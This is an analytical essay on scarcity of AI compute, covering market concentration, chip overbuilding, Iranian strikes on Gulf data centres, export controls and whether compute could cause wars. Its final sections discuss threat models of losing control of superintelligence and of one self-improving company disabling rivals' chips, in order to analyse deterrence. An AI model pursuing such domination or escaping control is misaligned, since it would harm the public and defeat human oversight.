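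A country without data centres can still use AI, because its people can use models that run on another continent. But it depends on foreign companies to keep selling access, and in a shortage those companies decide whom to serve first.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download free, reduce that dependence. Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model in early December. Such a short lag limits how long any company can charge a high price for a given level of ability. Dylan Patel says that anybody can rent a rack of Nvidia's chips, install Kimi and earn more than the rack costs. But running an open-weight model takes the same scarce chips, so it costs more to use when chip rents rise.

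### Whether two companies will buy most of the world's compute

Dylan Patel uses the same arithmetic to forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic will outbid everyone else for compute and control most of the usable supply by the end of 2028. A firm that runs open models might earn a little over $15 million from a megawatt that earns Anthropic $50 million. SpaceX has already charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt. Patel puts OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share of new compute at about 30% in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever gets the newest ones soon has a large share of total compute.

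His figures for 2026 are imprecise. He says each company began the year with about 2 gigawatts and will end it with more than 5, while the world adds 30. If each finishes just above 5, their combined share of the new capacity is closer to a fifth.

Epoch AI found a much less concentrated market at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15% to 20% of the compute then in operation, and the five leading developers together had less than half. Much of the rest did work that few people think of as AI, such as choosing posts and advertisements for Instagram. But Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share to grow. In its illustration, if they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

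At that point they could grow only as fast as the world adds computing power. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year from a base of about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

Patel himself has doubts. He thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of new compute in 2028, and that Google, Meta and Amazon might refuse to sell so much at any price. Pichai's decision to put DeepMind first suggests that Patel is right to worry about a refusal. Governments could also stop companies from releasing their best models, which would reduce what they earn per megawatt and therefore what they can bid. The two leaders' share will probably grow, but a majority by 2028 looks much less likely.

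Patel also predicts that the two companies will keep more and more compute for their own research, which would be the greater threat to public access. The public could then get little of the new compute, even if the world builds a great deal of it.

### Counting the same buyers twice

In November 2026 Altman warned of the opposite problem, that chipmakers could build too much capacity because they are each counting on the same few buyers. Suppose a company needs 10 gigawatts of chips and negotiates with three suppliers because it doubts that any one of them can deliver. If each supplier prepares to make all 10, they will have 20 gigawatts of excess capacity.

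Altman is in a good position to know, since OpenAI is one of those buyers. Its agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom total 26 gigawatts. In October 2025 it also signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers of DRAM a month. At 170,000 wafers per gigawatt, a year of that supply would be enough for more than 60 gigawatts, about twice what Patel expects the whole world to add in 2026. The letters expressed an ambition and did not place orders, so a memory maker that built factories to meet them could end up without the sales it expected.

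There are early signs of spare capacity. In November Anthropic handed back some chips and SpaceX cut its rents for Blackwell chips by more than a quarter, according to a newsletter post by Parekh (2026), *AI*. In December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that startups were trying to offload servers. One of them earns tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, according to Faisal (2026) in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*. These companies signed long contracts when chips were hard to get, and they pay the same for the servers even when they don't use them.

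Rents for immediate use of compute have held up while rents on multi-year contracts are falling, as one would expect if compute is short today and buyers think it will be easier to get later. It may not get easier everywhere at once. CFi.CN reports a worry that chipmakers will produce more chips than data centres can install, and uninstalled chips would not relieve the shortage.

If a real glut comes, startups and poorer users will gain from lower prices, and Altman's case for building as fast as possible will look weaker. A glut would not refute his forecast, which is about what could happen if computing power is scarce. Another shortage could also follow, because chipmakers with unsold stock cancel their orders for new tools and would have to wait a year or two for replacements if demand picked up.

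## Attacks on data centres, and whether states would fight over compute

Iran attacked data centres in 2026, during a shortage of compute, but the shortage did not cause the war, so this was not the kind of conflict Altman had warned about. The United States and Israel began striking Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, that morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI.

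### What Iran hit, and what it only says it hit

AWS divides its regions into availability zones, which are separate enough that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE and impaired one in Bahrain, so backup plans built for a single local failure failed. Banking, payments and ride-hailing apps stopped working, and the disruption lasted more than 24 hours.

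AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

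The later attacks are harder to confirm. On 24 March w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that drone activity had disrupted the Bahrain region for the second time that month, although AWS's status page showed no new event. On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force separate from the regular army, said they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which Dubai denied. Iranian media also reported an attack on an Amazon facility in Bahrain. Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian strike had set fire to a company's premises. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* identifies the company as Batelco, a telecoms firm that hosts equipment for AWS. A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline, so the Iranian report about Bahrain is probably at least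 partly true.

A ceasefire took hold in April and collapsed in July. On 21 July the Guards said that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. CNBC could not verify the claim (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). The missiles may have turned a long outage into the permanent loss that AWS announced in September, but that is a guess.

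### Stargate UAE

The AWS sites were general-purpose cloud facilities, and Tom's Hardware noted in April that nobody knew whether Iran had hit any AI data centres. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi for about $30 billion, would be a much more important AI target. It is a 1-gigawatt cluster within a planned 5-gigawatt campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) described the campus as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project.

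On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Guards published a video with satellite images of the Stargate UAE campus. *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) notes that he threatened a strike if President Trump carried out his own threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (Tarre, 2026) found no confirmed attack on the campus as of 7 April. Iran may have spared the campus only because Trump did not carry out his threat, so its survival that month is poor evidence that Iran was bluffing.

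Because of the war, the UAE will probably spread the rest of the campus's planned capacity across the country, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead with some added protection. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

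The first 200 megawatts are due by the end of the year. *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (IT Business Net, 2026) still gave that date on 17 November. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports new agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi's government, energy companies and state investors.

### Fighting for compute, bombing it and using it

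Altman's phrase most naturally describes a war that a state fights to gain compute. Compute can also be a target in a war about something else, just as railways can, and armies can use AI to fight whatever the war is about.

Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf during a conflict in which at least one side used AI. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) cites news reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. Iranian state media said the attack in Bahrain was meant to find out what role such centres play in supporting the enemy's military. According to *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (The New Arab, 2026), Iran's Revolutionary Guards in July called the AWS region in Bahrain the "digital eye" of the American command in the Middle East.

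It is unknown whether the sites did any military work. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew, and suggests other plausible motives. Damaging American data centres hurts the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and may lower the American technology shares that matter to Trump's economic agenda. Cutting off payments and banking also makes ordinary people feel the effects of the war. Iran could pursue all of these aims at once, but achieving them would not have given it any computing power. If there had been twice as many data centres, Iran would have had the same reasons to attack and more targets.

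### Whether the strikes failed

Some analysts saw the strikes as the start of a new kind of warfare. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, called them "a harbinger of what's to come" and expected similar attacks beyond the Middle East. He pointed out that an attacker can shut a site down by destroying some of the cooling equipment outside, without reaching the computers.

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, an analysis for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Soliman (2026) argues that Iran tried and failed to frighten investors away from the Gulf, which still has state investors willing to wait for returns, cheap energy and a location close to users in South Asia and East Africa. The investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead. Soliman also doubts that attacking data centres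 was a new tactic, since Russia and Ukraine had both treated them as targets. RUSI, by contrast, calls the March attack the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure.

The two views are compatible. Soliman himself calls the strikes a "global inflection point" and recommends dispersing and hardening large sites, as the UAE now reportedly plans to do. Iran made building in the Gulf more expensive but did not stop it. Soliman was also writing in May, before AWS gave up on recovering the data.

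Soliman concludes that defending data centres is feasible, but his figures on air defence are less reassuring. By 6 May, Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, and the defenders had stopped about 95% of them. The remaining 5% came to 403 impacts, and direct hits on two buildings were enough to disable most of a cloud region. An air defence that works well for a country as a whole can still be inadequate for a site that holds tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips.

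### Export controls

So far, states have competed over compute mostly through trade policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it tightened the rules a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier rules. That summer it allowed the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25%, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review applications case by case. Those decisions did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. China has also pushed its companies to buy Chinese chips.

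US export controls give Washington something to bargain with. To get Nvidia's chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American sites. In this case, a state that was short of compute negotiated for it instead of using force.

A country that cannot get such a deal might become desperate, as Japan did in 1941. The United States cut off oil to Japan, which depended on American supplies, and within months Japan went to war to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies. The chip controls may be slowing China down, but they have not forced it to choose between war and collapse. China makes its own chips, though worse ones, and its best open-weight model is not far behind the leading American models.

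### Whether Taiwan's chip factories make an invasion more likely

Taiwan is where a war is most likely to affect the world's compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips, including Nvidia's, and China claims the island. Many Taiwanese call the industry a "silicon shield", on the theory that China would not risk destroying factories the world economy needs, and that the United States would defend them.

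China would be unlikely to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could control the company by force, because its factories depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. McKinney and Harris (2021) proposed in *Broken Nest* that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded, so that China would have less to gain.

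But an invader may also care about what its rival loses. If export controls already deny China the best chips that Taiwan makes, losing those chips would hurt the United States more than China, at least in AI. Tighter controls therefore weaken the shield. New chip factories in America might also weaken it, because they would give the United States less reason to fight for Taiwan. Soliman observes, however, that five decades of Chinese threats have made Taiwan's chip industry stronger.

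Taiwan's chip factories probably still make an invasion somewhat less likely, though this effect may fade. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than TSMC, so chips affect how damaging a war would be and when it might start more than they affect China's motive. An invasion would cause a severe shortage of compute, whereas Altman warned that a shortage could lead to war. More data centres in Texas or Ohio would not prevent the shortage, because they need the same Taiwanese chips.

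### What research on oil suggests

People have long expected wars over oil, so its history is a test of the idea that scarcity makes states fight. In *The Oil Wars Myth*, the political scientist Emily Meierding (2020) examined a century of conflicts and found that states very rarely start major wars to seize oil. Bolivia and Paraguay's war over the Chaco in the 1930s, which many people blame on oil, had other causes. Germany and Japan did fight for oilfields in the Second World War, but Meierding treats these as campaigns within wars that had begun for other reasons. Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 comes closest to a war for oil, but she argues that Saddam Hussein acted largely because he believed the United States intended to destroy his regime.

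Meierding explains the rarity of such wars by four obstacles that make conquered oil less valuable than it looks. The obstacles would mostly be greater for compute:

| Obstacle | Oilfield | Chip factory | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage during the invasion | Wells burn, but most of the oil stays underground | Delicate machines may never work again | Fire, water or a loss of cooling can disable it |
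| Resistance under occupation | Saboteurs can attack pipelines | Thousands of specialists would have to cooperate | Owners may erase data or lock the software |
| Punishment by other countries | Buyers may refuse the oil | Suppliers can withhold parts and materials | Chipmakers can withhold replacements |
| Lack of foreign investment | Output declines over time | The factory falls behind its competitors | The chips become outdated in a few years |

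Compute resembles oil in that economies and armies increasingly depend on it, a few places dominate its supply, and a government can cut others off. But a country with enough money, power and access to chips can build a data centre almost anywhere, whereas oil can be extracted only where it is found. Chips also become outdated quickly, while stored oil keeps its value. And a state that wants a rival's AI may not need the hardware, since it can try to steal the model instead.

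A resource can lead to war even when no state is trying to seize it. In *Fueling the Fire* (2013), the political scientist Jeff Colgan described eight ways oil can lead to war and estimated that between a quarter and a half of wars between states since 1973 were linked to at least one of them. Oil money can free an aggressive leader from domestic restraints, for example, or finance rebels. States may also clash over shipping routes, or go to war to stop a rival from dominating the market.

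Some of these routes have plausible counterparts in AI. A government that believed AI had given it a military advantage might take more risks. Undersea cables could become as contested as the shipping lanes used by oil tankers. Kahn reports that 17 cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. Meierding's findings suggest that a war to capture compute is unlikely, but Colgan's suggest that compute could still contribute to wars in other ways.

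### Whether building too much could provoke an attack

Because compute is easier to destroy than to capture, the most plausible attack on it would aim to keep it from a rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) develops this idea. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state close to superintelligence might soon be able to dominate all others, or might lose control of it, and that rivals would see either prospect as a threat to their survival. It predicts that those rivals would therefore sabotage the project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and hope that it would deter every state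 from racing ahead.

This is almost the reverse of Altman's warning, because here the danger comes from an enormous and successful buildout. Whether a government would really attack depends on a rough comparison:

chance that the attack prevents domination × harm from domination > cost of the attack and any retaliation

Suppose a government puts the harm an attack could prevent at 100 and its own losses from attacking at 40. It would attack only if it thought the chance of success was above 40%. That chance is low, because bombing one campus might delay a rival by a few months and leave its other sites, its researchers and copies of its models intact. If the rival has nuclear weapons, the attacker's losses could be as great as the harm prevented, and then no chance of success would be high enough.

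In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable but nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) argued that spies watching large data centres could miss a breakthrough that needs little compute, or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and provoke a needless attack.

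Other RAND researchers doubt that AI would cause a major war. In *Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't* (2025), Burdette, Mueller and colleagues considered several routes to war, including a sudden shift in the balance of power and bad decisions by leaders who rely on AI. They found each possible but unlikely, since states need political reasons to fight and new technology alone seldom creates them.

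The Gulf strikes strengthen one part of the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, because they showed that cheap drones can disable data centres and that a government will use them to do so. But Iran was already under attack, and its targets were in small states without nuclear weapons. China would face far greater risks if it bombed a data centre in Texas. The theory also depends on data centres remaining vulnerable, and the UAE's response suggests that governments will want to put them underground once they have been attacked.

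In October 2026 The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had described a related danger to OpenAI employees while outlining three proposals for developing AI safely. In one, a single company builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." He included it only for completeness, according to 龙 in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*. The other two proposals were an international regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he favours, and a merger of the leading laboratories' work.

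Altman's warning described a scenario rather than a forecast, and it became public through people who knew what he had said. In this scenario, the leading company deliberately creates the scarcity by taking compute away from everyone else, which it could do however much computing capacity had been built beforehand. A government that thought a foreign company was close to doing this would have the motive for sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe. Altman also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind its competitors.
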